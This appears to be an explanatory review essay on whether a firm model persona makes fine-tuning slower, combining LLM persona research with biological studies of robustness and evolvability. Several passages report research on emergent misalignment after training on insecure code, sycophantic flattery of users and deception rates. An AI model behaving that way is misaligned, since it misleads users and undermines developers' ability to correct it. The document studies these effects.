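# Does a stable model persona trade off against how easily fine-tuning reshapes it?

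## What is a model's persona, and what would a trade-off look like?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models, and users soon notice that each has a character. One is patient and wordy, another jokes, and most decline to help build a bomb. Researchers call this character the model's persona. Developers want the persona to stay stable when a user pressures the model to change it. They also keep training existing models to add skills or fix faults, and nobody has established whether a more stable persona is harder to change through this training. Lambert states in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, that as of 2026 the field does not know the core trade-offs of training a model's character.

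### How a model gets its behaviour

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights over many steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change each weight to improve the model's score on those examples, and adjusts the weights slightly. The learning rate controls the size of these changes. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

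The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which will continue a forum argument as readily as a chemistry lecture. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations and train the model to reproduce the assistant's side of them. In preference training, a person or another model marks the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model, whether by the original developer or by a customer with a few hundred examples.

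Updating every weight takes a lot of memory and compute, so many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, up to a scaling factor, where $B$ is $d$ by $r$, $A$ is $r$ by $k$, and the rank $r$ is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-32 adapter for it has about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

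### Many characters, one Assistant

The word "persona" has no settled definition (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026). Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, use it for any consistent pattern of behaviour that fits a brief description, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define it more narrowly as whatever persists across all the documents of one speaker, and they treat consistent values as essential. Under their definition, someone can write stiffly at work and loosely to friends and still have one persona. Flattery alone counts as a persona under Mukherjee and colleagues' definition but could only be one trait of a persona under Minder and colleagues'.

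In the broader sense, a persona is the set of traits, values and manner that a model shows consistently across conversations, and the default persona is the Assistant. This sense fits the worry about stability better, because a developer who fears that a persona will change is concerned about the whole set. Most experiments still measure one trait at a time, and a result about flattery may not hold for honesty.

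Having a character is also different from being able to play one. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) separates the behaviour a model expresses from the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that elicits it. A model can score near zero for cruelty by default but high when it is prompted to play a villain.

Much recent work on where the Assistant comes from starts with the persona selection model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named and set out this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, though it had many forerunners. Predicting text well requires predicting the people in it, so during pretraining a model learns to simulate many real people, fictional characters and film robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

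Marks and colleagues also state the idea in terms of probability. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, that it is rude, or that it is manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence that gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's answer and less to the others. The result is a new distribution rather than one fixed character, and the context of a conversation can shift it again.

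An example with invented numbers shows what this implies for fine-tuning. Suppose the odds after post-training are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and the model is then fine-tuned on answers that a malicious Assistant would be twice as likely to give. Each example halves the odds, so after seven examples the Assistant is more likely to be malicious ($2^7 = 128$). If the odds had started at 999 to 1, it would take ten examples. The firmer persona is harder to change, but odds about ten times higher add only three examples. Real training is messier because the learning rate also affects how far each example moves the weights, and Marks and colleagues themselves think that strictly equating fine-tuning with this kind of updating is somewhat too strong a claim for the evidence.

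The looser claim, that post-training selects a character more than it builds one, has decent support. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at successive points in its pretraining. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that tracks a trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them to the finished assistant's activations still strengthened the trait. The earliest directions were rough, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to their final form, where 1 would mean the same direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that the main lines of variation among characters were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, though the base model was processing text that the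 post-trained one had written.

However, the Assistant differs from the other personas a model can adopt. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing their own text, and interprets this as recognition of the Assistant. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, judge the persona selection model "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive. They used several methods to raise each of 24 traits in three models. When supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning targeted the same trait, their side effects correlated at only 0.42, and the persona selection model does not explain why the training method should matter so much.

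### Stable against what?

A persona's stability is how little it changes under a given perturbation, so a claim of stability means little unless it specifies the perturbation. A prompt is the lightest kind, since it changes the model's input but not its weights. Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures and demands that a model reflect on its own workings pull it away from the Assistant persona. They concluded that post-training tethers models to that persona only loosely. A researcher can also change the activations directly, for instance by adding a persona vector while the model generates text.

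The other two kinds change the weights. One is noise, and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) mentions a common source, quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. The other is further training. Noise moves the weights in no particular direction, whereas training moves them in whatever direction improves the score fastest, so a persona might survive a large random disturbance and still be changed by a much smaller training update.

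Making a model steadier in one way can make it less steady in another. In *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers was associated with steadier performance across 16 assigned characters, but it could also weaken a model's ability to stay in character when a user wanted it to. This trade-off is between two ways of responding to prompts, and it doesn't show what happens when somebody retrains the model.

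### What "easy to reshape" can mean

A hospital that fine-tunes a model to fill in its discharge forms wants the model to learn a new skill while keeping the same Assistant persona. Task adaptability is how readily the model learns the skill, and persona adaptability is how readily fine-tuning changes the persona, whether or not the hospital wants that. The two can vary separately in practice. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured capability and persona drift separately across several training objectives, and found that objectives which explicitly limit how far a model departs from its earlier behaviour prevented most drift, but required more tuning effort or lost some capability.

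Persona changes can also be wanted or unwanted. Fine-tuning on insecure code can produce emergent misalignment, an unwanted change in which a model misbehaves broadly after training on narrow harmful data. A wanted change might be training a released model to stop flattering its users. Both kinds of change happen through the weights. Developers would like selective stability, meaning a persona that resists harmful changes but stays open to corrections, and it is not obvious that training can achieve this.

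The simplest hypothesis is that stability reduces all later change, so a model with a firm persona learns the discharge forms slowly, resists the effects of training on insecure code, and keeps flattering users despite training to stop. Any heavy earlier training might have this effect, whatever it taught. A rival hypothesis comes from evolutionary biology, where resistance to mutation can help a population adapt. The population can drift along a neutral network, which is a set of genotypes that produce the same form and are connected by single mutations. By analogy, a persona that stays the same when the weights change would give training more room to find new skills.

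The two properties may also be independent, since whatever keeps a persona steady in conversation may have nothing to do with how the weights respond to training. The remaining hypothesis, to which the persona selection model gives some support, is that the answer depends on the kind of change. A kind Assistant and a malicious one are about equally likely to complete a form correctly, so training on a correctly completed form should not change the odds between them, however lopsided those odds are. An example that contradicts the persona, however, has to overcome those odds. By this reasoning, a firm persona would make a model no harder to adapt to new tasks but harder to correct, unless willingness to accept correction were itself part of the persona.

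Results from only one kind of fine-tune cannot distinguish between the four hypotheses. If a model with a firmer persona resists harmful data, for example, that result is consistent with three of them.

### Speed, endpoint and spillover

Even for a single fine-tune, "harder to change" can mean more than one thing. For example, two hypothetical models might both start out showing none of a new behaviour and go through the same training.

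| Training steps | Model A shows the behaviour | Model B shows the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 50% | 30% |
| 80 | 72% | 50% |
| 160 | 86% | 72% |
| 600 | 90% | 90% |

Speed is measured by the number of steps a model takes to reach a chosen threshold. With the threshold at half of all answers, A needs 40 steps and B needs 80. The endpoint is the behaviour when training ends, at step 600, and it is the same for both models. A researcher who stopped at step 40 would call B resistant, while one who looked only at step 600 would miss that B changed more slowly.

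Hunter and colleagues found that one epoch of supervised fine-tuning was enough for their Qwen models but had no measurable effect on Nemotron-3-Super-120B, so they trained Nemotron for three. It would have looked immune to fine-tuning if they had stopped after one.

The threshold also needs care because, in a small sample, one odd answer can shift the point at which a model appears to cross it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) marks a checkpoint as dangerous once more than 6% of its scoreable answers are misaligned. That threshold lies between a noise floor of about 1.4% and the roughly 8% at which misbehaviour becomes conspicuous. The paper's noise calculation assumes 72 answers, so 6% is between four and five answers.

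The spillover ratio is the change in untargeted traits divided by the change in the targeted trait. If training that targets bad medical advice raises it by 80 percentage points and raises bad financial advice by 20, the ratio is 0.25. Hunter and colleagues, who score traits on a log-odds scale, found a median ratio of 0.27 over 237 successful runs.

A low ratio is tempting evidence of a contained, well-behaved fine-tune, but the ratio can vary with nothing more than the length of training. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and tested them in others. They converted each rate to a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1) and found that the points for a given pair of domains fell close to a straight line:

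$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{off}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{on}})$$

Here $p_{\text{on}}$ is the rate in the training domain, $p_{\text{off}}$ is the rate outside it, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the conversion. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, but the choice of layers to train could change its slope. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, updating only the three earliest layers gave a slope of 0.63, while updating only the last three gave 0.37.

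For example, suppose a model follows an invented line with $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, and its trained behaviour and off-target rates both start near zero. When the trained behaviour reaches 50%, the off-target rate is 16%, a ratio of 0.32. When it reaches 90%, the off-target rate is 41% and the ratio is 0.45, even though the model's tendency to generalise hasn't changed. Spillover comparisons are therefore safest between models with the same on-target change, or between whole lines.

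The ratio also misleads when the denominator is tiny. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives the example of a model that ignores a prompt describing someone's attitude to risk. Its answers about the colour of a phone case will be perfectly steady, but that steadiness is worth reporting only alongside the prompt's effect on decisions about risk. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has a subtler problem because it measured a narrow trained behaviour and broad misalignment on the same judged scale, with different cut-offs. The paper warns that the two measurements are therefore not independent, so part of any link between them may come from the shared scale.

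### What a fair comparison has to match

**Starting score.** A model that already deceives in 60% of test cases has less room to get worse than one that deceives in 10%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, whose benchmark covers eight kinds of misbehaviour, divide each rise by the room available:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

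A rise from 10% to 55% and a rise from 60% to 80% both give an adjusted figure of 0.5, though the raw changes are 45 and 20 points. Neither measure is the true one, but the adjusted figure can make a modest rise from a high base look large. Domingues and colleagues also publish the raw differences.

In the table above, B at 80 steps matches A at 40, and B at 160 matches A at 80. Two identical models would show roughly the same pattern if one were trained at half the learning rate of the other. Using the same rate for everything doesn't solve this when the training methods differ, because they need different rates. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) puts typical LoRA rates at 10 to 100 times those of full fine-tuning, and *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that several LoRA methods reached about the same peak once each had a suitable rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*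 (2026), a study of classifiers for unsafe prompts, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its preset rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. But tuning the rate separately for each model makes a comparison of speed unreliable, because the slower model may simply have received smaller updates. Running several rates and comparing whole curves takes more compute but is much safer.

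A model may also appear stable because the adapter changes too little of it. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B shifted by an average of 0.001 across thirteen datasets, compared with 0.565 for the most susceptible model. Their adapter changed the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers and did not change the different mechanism used in the other 48. They suggest that this limited reach could explain the result, though the model could also be unusually stable.

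Character training, which aims to give a model a chosen persona, also increases the total amount of training. If the model later proves slow to change, the cause could be the character or the extra steps, and separating the two requires a control model given an equal amount of training that doesn't target a persona. Minder and colleagues matched the training text in a similar comparison. They added passages expressing chosen values either throughout pretraining or only near its end, and both versions learned from exactly the same text. On one test of risky choices, the advantage of adding the passages early grew from about 4 points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one that had also seen five times as much text. Researchers comparing models with different amounts of pretraining could mistake that growth for a difference in method.

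A neutral control is also useful after fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues trained models on data that targeted no particular trait, and traits still shifted. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the repeatability of a model's answers within an assigned character fell by 75% after training on insecure code. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the drop was not specific to insecure code.

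The judge that scores a model's answers is usually another language model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that an alignment score is always relative to the judge, so two laboratories with different judges could rank the same two models in opposite orders. Domingues and colleagues compute each change separately for two judges from different model families and average the results. Hunter and colleagues rescored 1,200 answers with a second judge and found a correlation of 0.92 overall, but as low as 0.69 for individual traits. A model that has become worse at reasoning also gives more false answers, which a judge can score as malice. Domingues and colleagues flag any model that loses more than five percentage points on ordinary capability tests while its misalignment rises. The model with their highest misalignment score, Ministral-3-14B, had lost 6.67 points.

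## How can resistance to mutation help evolution?

Living things have kept evolving for billions of years even though they are robust, meaning that they resist the effects of mutation. This is puzzling because robustness seems to work against evolvability, the capacity to produce new, heritable and potentially useful forms. Natural selection needs heritable differences, which mutation supplies. If most mutations change nothing about an organism's form or function, selection has fewer differences to act on, and the organism should adapt more slowly when its environment changes.

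A mutation with no visible effect can still change what the next mutation does. A useful form that was two mutations away may then be only one away. Whether this makes up for the variation lost through resistance depends on the size of each effect, and much of the theory comes from studies of RNA.

### Sequences, structures and neighbours

RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself where units pair up, mainly G with C and A with U, and the pattern of pairs is the molecule's secondary structure. The sequence is the genotype (the inherited information), and the secondary structure is the phenotype (the form that information produces). This structure is convenient to study because it affects what the molecule can do and a computer can quickly predict it from the sequence.

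Many sequences fold into the same structure. There are $4^n$ sequences of length $n$ but only about $1.8^n$ structures, according to Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*. At the length he studied, 30 units, there are about a billion billion sequences and roughly 45 million structures. The sequences are distributed very unevenly among the structures. In his sample of a million sequences, the most common structure appeared about 1,600 times as often as the rarest.

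Two sequences are neighbours if they differ in one unit. Each unit can change into three others, so a sequence of 30 units has 90 neighbours, which form its one-mutation neighbourhood. A neighbour with the same structure is a neutral neighbour. A lineage can move from one neutral neighbour to the next along its neutral network and end up with a very different sequence while keeping the same structure throughout.

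The biologist John Maynard Smith illustrated the idea in 1970 with a word game. The player turns WORD into GENE one letter at a time, and every step has to be a real word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Any four-letter string has 100 neighbours, because each letter can change into 25 others. Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues counted 4,175 valid Scrabble words among the 456,976 possible strings (*Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness and Can Both Reduce and Enhance Evolvability*, 2016). If those words were scattered at random, each would have slightly less than one valid neighbour on average, and players would often get stuck. Real words have about 11, because they share patterns such as a vowel in second place. Greenbury and colleagues found the same kind of clustering in models of RNA and proteins, where genotypes with the same phenotype lie much closer together than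 they would by chance.

### One genotype or a whole network

Wagner resolved the paradox by measuring robustness and evolvability first for a single genotype and then for a phenotype, across all the genotypes that produce it.

| | Robustness | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|
| One genotype | Number of neutral neighbours it has | Number of different new phenotypes among its neighbours |
| One phenotype | Average number of neutral neighbours over all its genotypes | Number of different new phenotypes one mutation away from any of its genotypes |

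An example with invented numbers shows why the answer can be opposite at the two levels. Suppose every genotype has 100 neighbours. A robust phenotype has 1,000 genotypes, each with 80 neutral neighbours, and a fragile phenotype has 25 genotypes, each with 20 neutral neighbours.

| | Robust phenotype | Fragile phenotype |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral neighbours per genotype | 80 | 20 |
| New phenotypes within reach of one genotype | at most 20 | at most 80 |
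| Genotypes in the network | 1,000 | 25 |
| New phenotypes within reach of the whole network | at most 20,000 | at most 2,000 |

A single robust genotype has a quarter as many new phenotypes within reach as a fragile one, but the robust network has up to ten times as many as the fragile network. These figures are upper bounds, because two genotypes in a network can share a neighbour and two different neighbours can have the same phenotype. If nine in ten of the robust network's 20,000 neighbours were repeats and none of the fragile network's were, the robust network would have no advantage.

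In real RNA, different neighbourhoods often contain the same new structures, but these repeats don't cancel the advantage. Across 75,000 single sequences, Wagner found a rank correlation of −0.64 between robustness and evolvability, so the intuitive trade-off holds at that level. For whole structures, he took 25,000 common ones and sampled 100 sequences from each, and the correlation was +0.55. The number of sequences per structure varied by a factor of 1,600 in his samples, while the robustness of those sequences varied by a factor of only 37. Neighbourhoods within a network also differed. When he pooled the new structures around 100 sequences from one network, a median of 60% remained after he removed repeats, compared with the 1% that would have remained if all 100 neighbourhoods had been identical.

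No one can list every sequence in such a network, so Wagner estimated a structure's evolvability by multiplying the number of new structures in the sample by how common the structure is. Common structures are also more robust, so the multiplication itself inflates the +0.55 correlation. His simulated populations avoid this problem. He started each one with 500 identical sequences, gave every sequence one mutation per generation, and replaced any that lost the original structure with copies of those that had kept it. After ten generations, populations with a common, robust structure could reach an average of 2,118 different new structures with one more mutation, compared with 874 for those with a rare, fragile structure. The robust populations lost fewer members to harmful mutations and so built up more varied sequences. Across 4,000 structures the link was weaker, with a correlation of 0.27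 between how common a structure was and how much variation its population could reach.

### Variety and usefulness

Wagner also tested whether robustness helps a sequence reach the particular phenotype its environment requires, which is different from having many new phenotypes within reach. He let sequences mutate at random towards a chosen target structure and counted the steps. The robustness of the starting sequence made almost no difference. The typical walk passed through 63 other structures on the way, so any advantage from the starting sequence was soon lost.

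Wei and Zhang (2017), in *Why Phenotype Robustness Promotes Phenotype Evolvability*, got a different result with short DNA sequences, where the phenotype is the protein that a sequence binds to. In their simulations, a more robust starting phenotype made it more likely that a target would appear within 10,000 generations (a correlation of 0.45 in data from mice). The results probably differ because every phenotype except the start and the target was lethal in these simulations. The population had to stay on its original network until a mutation could produce the target, so the properties of that network mattered throughout. Robustness seems to help most when a population must keep its current phenotype until it finds the new one.

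Wei and Zhang also found the positive correlation between robustness and evolvability across phenotypes when they assigned phenotypes to genotypes at random, so it doesn't depend on biology. A phenotype with more genotypes has more neutral neighbours by chance, which raises its robustness, and more neighbours in total, which raises its evolvability. In random maps the gain in evolvability soon levels off, because a fairly small set of genotypes already has nearly every phenotype next to it. The effect is still real, but because it can arise from random assignment, finding the correlation in a new system is weak evidence that the system is specially built to evolve.

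The correlation also depends on what a researcher compares. *Evolvability and robustness: A paradox restored* (2017), a reply to Wagner, sampled many random maps from genotype to phenotype. Within a single map, the more robust phenotypes were usually more evolvable, but maps with higher average robustness had lower average evolvability. The paper interprets this to mean that robustness helps evolvability among the possible states of one characteristic, while across different characteristics of an organism, the more robust ones are harder to change. It also argues that the relationship tends to be negative for traits with an order or a scale, such as size, and concludes that Wagner's result rests on "strict and somewhat unrealistic biological assumptions".

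Two later studies relaxed some of those assumptions. Wagner had treated all mutations as equally likely, although swaps between A and G, or between C and U, happen more often than others. Partha and Raman (2014), in *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability*, gave these swaps more weight. The correlation between robustness and evolvability stayed near −0.75 for single sequences, but for structures it fell from 0.68 with equal weights to 0.49 with realistic weights and 0.39 with extreme weights. Martin (2026), in *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps*, allowed each genotype to produce a mixture of phenotypes, as a real RNA molecule does when it switches between folds. The trade-off for single genotypes remained. For phenotypes, the relationship was never negative, but it was not always clearly positive. Wagner's finding that robust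 genotypes are less evolvable is therefore firmer than his finding that robust phenotypes are more evolvable.

### How long a population waits

Counting the new phenotypes within a population's reach doesn't measure how long the population takes to find one. In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) calculated this time for one particular new phenotype, using a model with five parameters.

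| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their main example |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | Number of individuals | 10,000 |
| $\mu$ | Chance that an offspring carries a mutation | 0.001 |
| $q$ | Chance that a mutation is neutral (robustness) | varied from 0 to 1 |
| $K$ | Phenotypes within one mutation of a given genotype | 5, 30 or 100 |
| $P$ | Alternative phenotypes in total | 100 |

At each step, a randomly chosen individual has one offspring, which replaces another member of the population. The offspring mutates with probability $\mu$. If the mutation is neutral, the offspring keeps its parent's phenotype but gets a new genotype, whose neighbourhood contains a new set of $K$ phenotypes drawn at random from the $P$ alternatives. If the mutation isn't neutral, the offspring takes on one of the $K$ phenotypes in its parent's neighbourhood. At first all the alternatives are lethal, so the survivors differ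 only in genotype. The environment then changes, and one of the $P$ alternatives becomes the best phenotype. The adaptation time is how long it then takes for an individual with that phenotype to appear.

Draghi and colleagues call an individual adaptable if the new best phenotype is among the $K$ in its neighbourhood. A fresh neutral genotype has a chance of $K/P$ of being adaptable, so the population gains new adaptable genotypes at a rate of

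$$N\mu \times q \times \frac{K}{P} \quad \text{per generation.}$$

An adaptable individual still needs the right mutation, and each of its offspring has it with probability

$$\mu \times (1-q) \times \frac{1}{K}.$$

Robustness raises the first quantity and lowers the second. The table shows both for $K = 5$. Its last column gives the average wait when $K = P = 100$, which follows from the second formula because every individual is then adaptable.

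| Robustness $q$ | New adaptable genotypes per generation ($K = 5$) | Chance that an adaptable parent's offspring has the new phenotype ($K = 5$) | Average wait ($K = P = 100$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.018% | 11 generations |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.010% | 20 generations |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.002% | 100 generations |

When $K$ is 5, a population with very low robustness consists mostly of near-identical survivors, and there is a good chance that none of them is adaptable. The population then has to wait for a rare neutral mutation that brings the right phenotype within reach, and then for the mutation that produces it. A population with very high robustness has plenty of adaptable members, but almost all their offspring have the same phenotype as their parents. Adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of robustness. The product of the two formulas roughly explains why, because it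 contains $q(1-q)$, which is largest when $q$ is one half. The full calculation also accounts for adaptable lineages dying out by chance, and the best level of robustness rises as $K/P$ falls.

When $K$ equals $P$, every genotype is already one mutation away from every phenotype, so neutral mutations don't make any new ones accessible. Robustness then only slows adaptation, as the last column shows, so the naive view is correct in this case.

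Raising the population size or mutation rate moves the waiting times closer to the naive pattern, probably because a large or fast-mutating population soon contains adaptable individuals even when few mutations are neutral. Robustness therefore helps most in populations with little variation.

Draghi and colleagues checked whether the model's simplifications drive the result. They let a neutral mutation replace only part of the neighbourhood, let $K$ depend on $q$, let both vary from genotype to genotype, and made the alternative phenotypes harmful rather than lethal. An intermediate level of robustness remained optimal under every change. They also estimated the parameters for RNA sequences of 40 units. A typical sequence had about 19 of more than 60,000 structures within reach, and a neutral mutation replaced roughly 30% of the neighbourhood. These estimates put RNA far from the case in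 which robustness can only hinder adaptation, and simulated RNA populations also adapted fastest at intermediate robustness.

Because the curve peaks in the middle, a comparison of one robust strain with one fragile strain could show that robustness helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on where the two strains fall relative to the peak. Draghi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring evolvability across a wide range of robustness, which few of the laboratory tests had done.

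### Drift towards well-connected genotypes

The basic model gives every genotype in a network the same robustness, but in real networks some genotypes have many neutral neighbours and others have few. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) shows that, over the generations, a population gathers at the genotypes with many neutral neighbours, even though every genotype in the network is equally fit. This happens because individuals with many neutral neighbours lose fewer of their offspring to harmful mutations.

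A network of five genotypes is enough to show the effect. Suppose a central genotype has four neutral neighbours, and each of those has only the central one. If the population were spread evenly, a fifth of it would be at the centre and the average individual would have 1.6 neutral neighbours. The equilibrium share $x_s$ of each genotype $s$ instead satisfies

$$\lambda\, x_s = \sum_{t} x_t ,$$

where the sum runs over the neutral neighbours of $s$, and $\lambda$ is the largest number for which the equations have a solution. Here $\lambda = 2$, with a third of the population at the centre and a sixth at each outer genotype. This $\lambda$ is also the average number of neutral neighbours per individual, so the population has become 25% more robust than an even spread would be. Neither the mutation rate nor the size of the fitness advantage appears in the equation. Only the shape of the network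 matters.

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the prediction on a network of 51,028 RNA sequences, each 18 units long, that fold into the same structure. The sequences had an average of 12.0 neutral neighbours out of 54, and the theory predicted that a population would settle at 15.7. Simulated populations settled there whether they started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or one with 24. They were therefore 31% more robust than a population spread evenly over the network, although selection had not acted on robustness itself. The drawback is that each individual has fewer neighbours with a different structure, about 38 on average instead of 42.

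The effect needs a large supply of mutations. If the population size multiplied by the mutation rate is well below one, nearly all individuals share one genotype at any time, and the population moves through the network as a unit without favouring the well-connected parts. In the RNA simulations, the full effect appeared only when that product reached about 500.

### What the argument needs

Robustness can help evolution only under certain conditions, which RNA often meets and which other systems, including a language model's weights, might not. One condition is that the genotypes producing a phenotype form a large network connected by single mutations. Greenbury and colleagues put the threshold for large networks at roughly one neutral neighbour per genotype, which RNA and the protein models usually exceed. Even above this threshold, the genotypes may be split among separate networks. In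 RNA, single mutations cannot turn a C–G pair into a G–C pair without breaking the pair on the way, so the sequences for a structure with $n$ pairs are divided among roughly $2^n$ networks, or about 64 for six pairs. A population may therefore be able to reach only a small fraction of the genotypes that produce its phenotype.

The population also needs time to drift. If it has just descended from a single robust genotype, mutation can produce only the few new structures near that genotype, so the population is worse off than a fragile one if the environment changes immediately. Wagner simulated populations of ten individuals with a low mutation rate, so nearly all of them shared the same genotype at any time. The robust populations could initially reach fewer new structures than the fragile ones, but they found more over 10,000 generations.

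Finally, different parts of the network must have different neighbours. Draghi and colleagues' case of $K = P$ is the extreme failure of this condition, and milder failures are common. Greenbury and colleagues found that neutral neighbours have more similar surroundings than two random members of the same network, which slows the discovery of new phenotypes. They cite earlier work on an RNA molecule of 76 units, in which each step along the network revealed only about 20 new structures, although every sequence has 228 neighbours. The problem may be worse for proteins. In *Robustness versus evolvability*, a commentary on the Draghi model, Bornberg-Bauer and Kramer (2010) compare RNA networks to strands of spaghetti that pass close to one another everywhere, and protein networks to dense blobs with robust centres and only a few exits near the edge. But Greenbury and colleagues found that one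 of their protein models was well connected, and they regard the question as open for real proteins.

Whether this condition holds can depend on the source of the robustness. Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Degenerate neutrality creates evolvable fitness landscapes*, simulated fleets in which each vehicle could do two kinds of task, and replaced the vehicles one at a time. Some fleets had groups of identical vehicles. In others, any two vehicles overlapped only partly in what they could do. Both kinds of fleet could absorb some replacements without losing much performance. But the fleets with identical vehicles could reach very few new patterns of capability, while those with partial overlap could reach orders of magnitude more.

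## What do experiments on living and digital organisms show?

Biologists have tested whether robustness helps adaptation in enzymes, RNA molecules, viruses and computer programs that copy themselves. It helped in most of the protein experiments, but the results for programs and viruses are mixed.

### A margin of stability

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually has to fold into a particular shape to work. Most proteins are only slightly more stable than they need to be to stay folded, and most mutations make them less stable. A mutation that would give an enzyme a useful new ability can therefore fail because the mutated enzyme no longer folds. Extra stability doesn't improve what the enzyme does now, but it can keep the enzyme folded after a destabilising mutation.

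In *Protein stability promotes evolvability* (2006), Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues tested this idea on two versions of cytochrome P450 BM3, an enzyme that adds oxygen to fatty acids. The versions differed at 8 of 464 amino acids and were about equally active. Ten minutes of heating destroyed half of the marginally stable version at 47°C and half of the stable one at 62°C. The researchers copied both genes with an error-prone method that introduced an average of 4.5 mutations per gene. Among 522 mutants of each version, 61% of those from the stable version still folded, compared with 33% of those from the marginally stable one. The researchers then looked for mutants with new or improved activity on five other molecules.

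| Molecule | Mutants screened from each version | Improved mutants of the marginal enzyme | Improved mutants of the stable enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propranolol | 1,190 | 3 | 7 |
| 3-Phenoxytoluene | 2,210 | 0 | 4 |
| Naproxen | 2,210 | 0 | 1 |
| Phenoxyacetic acid | 1,785 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-Methylbenzofuran | 765 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8,160 | 4 | 13 |

If the two versions were equally good starting points, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would still occur about one time in 20, so the totals are only modest evidence. The individual mutations are stronger evidence. Naproxen, an anti-inflammatory drug, has a negative charge that probably keeps it out of the enzyme's water-repelling pocket. One mutation put a positive charge in the pocket, which let the stable enzyme act on naproxen but lowered its stability by 8°C. When Bloom and colleagues made the same change to the marginal enzyme, they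 got only misfolded, inactive protein. A mutation that gave the stable enzyme activity on 3-phenoxytoluene lowered its stability by 7°C and also left the marginal enzyme unable to fold. Both versions became slightly more active on propranolol after a mutation that hardly affected stability.

Bloom and colleagues could not tell whether useful mutations are more destabilising than others. If they are, extra stability should increase the number of improved mutants by a larger factor than the number that fold. The stable enzyme had about three times as many improved mutants and only 1.8 times as many folded ones, but the researchers considered the numbers too small to settle the question.

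Protein engineers now use extra stability deliberately. *Engineering Strategies to Overcome the Stability–Function Trade-Off in Proteins* describes starting from a highly stable parent protein as one way to get new functions. Something similar may have happened in nature. *Thermostable ancestors enabled evolutionary diversification of promiscuous chemical defence enzymes* concludes that a family of P450 enzymes with varied specialities descended from very heat-stable ancestors that acted slowly on a broad range of molecules.

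### How proteins become robust

Natural selection doesn't favor more stability than a protein needs, so mutations tend to erode any excess. The theory of neutral networks nevertheless predicts that a large population with many mutations will evolve towards robust genotypes. Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*. They evolved P450 enzymes, and a mutant survived if it kept at least 75% of the original activity. One population had 435 members. The other 22 had one member each, so a new mutation either replaced the old sequence or disappeared.

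After 15 generations, 50% of new mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the single-member populations after 25 generations. The proteins from the large population were also more stable, although the mutation rate and the survival rule were the same for both. The researchers ran the large population only once, but its robustness changed little from one generation to the next. They estimate that many viruses and some bacteria have enough mutations per generation for this effect, and that humans and other multicellular organisms probably don't. The experiment did not test whether the more robust proteins gained new functions faster.

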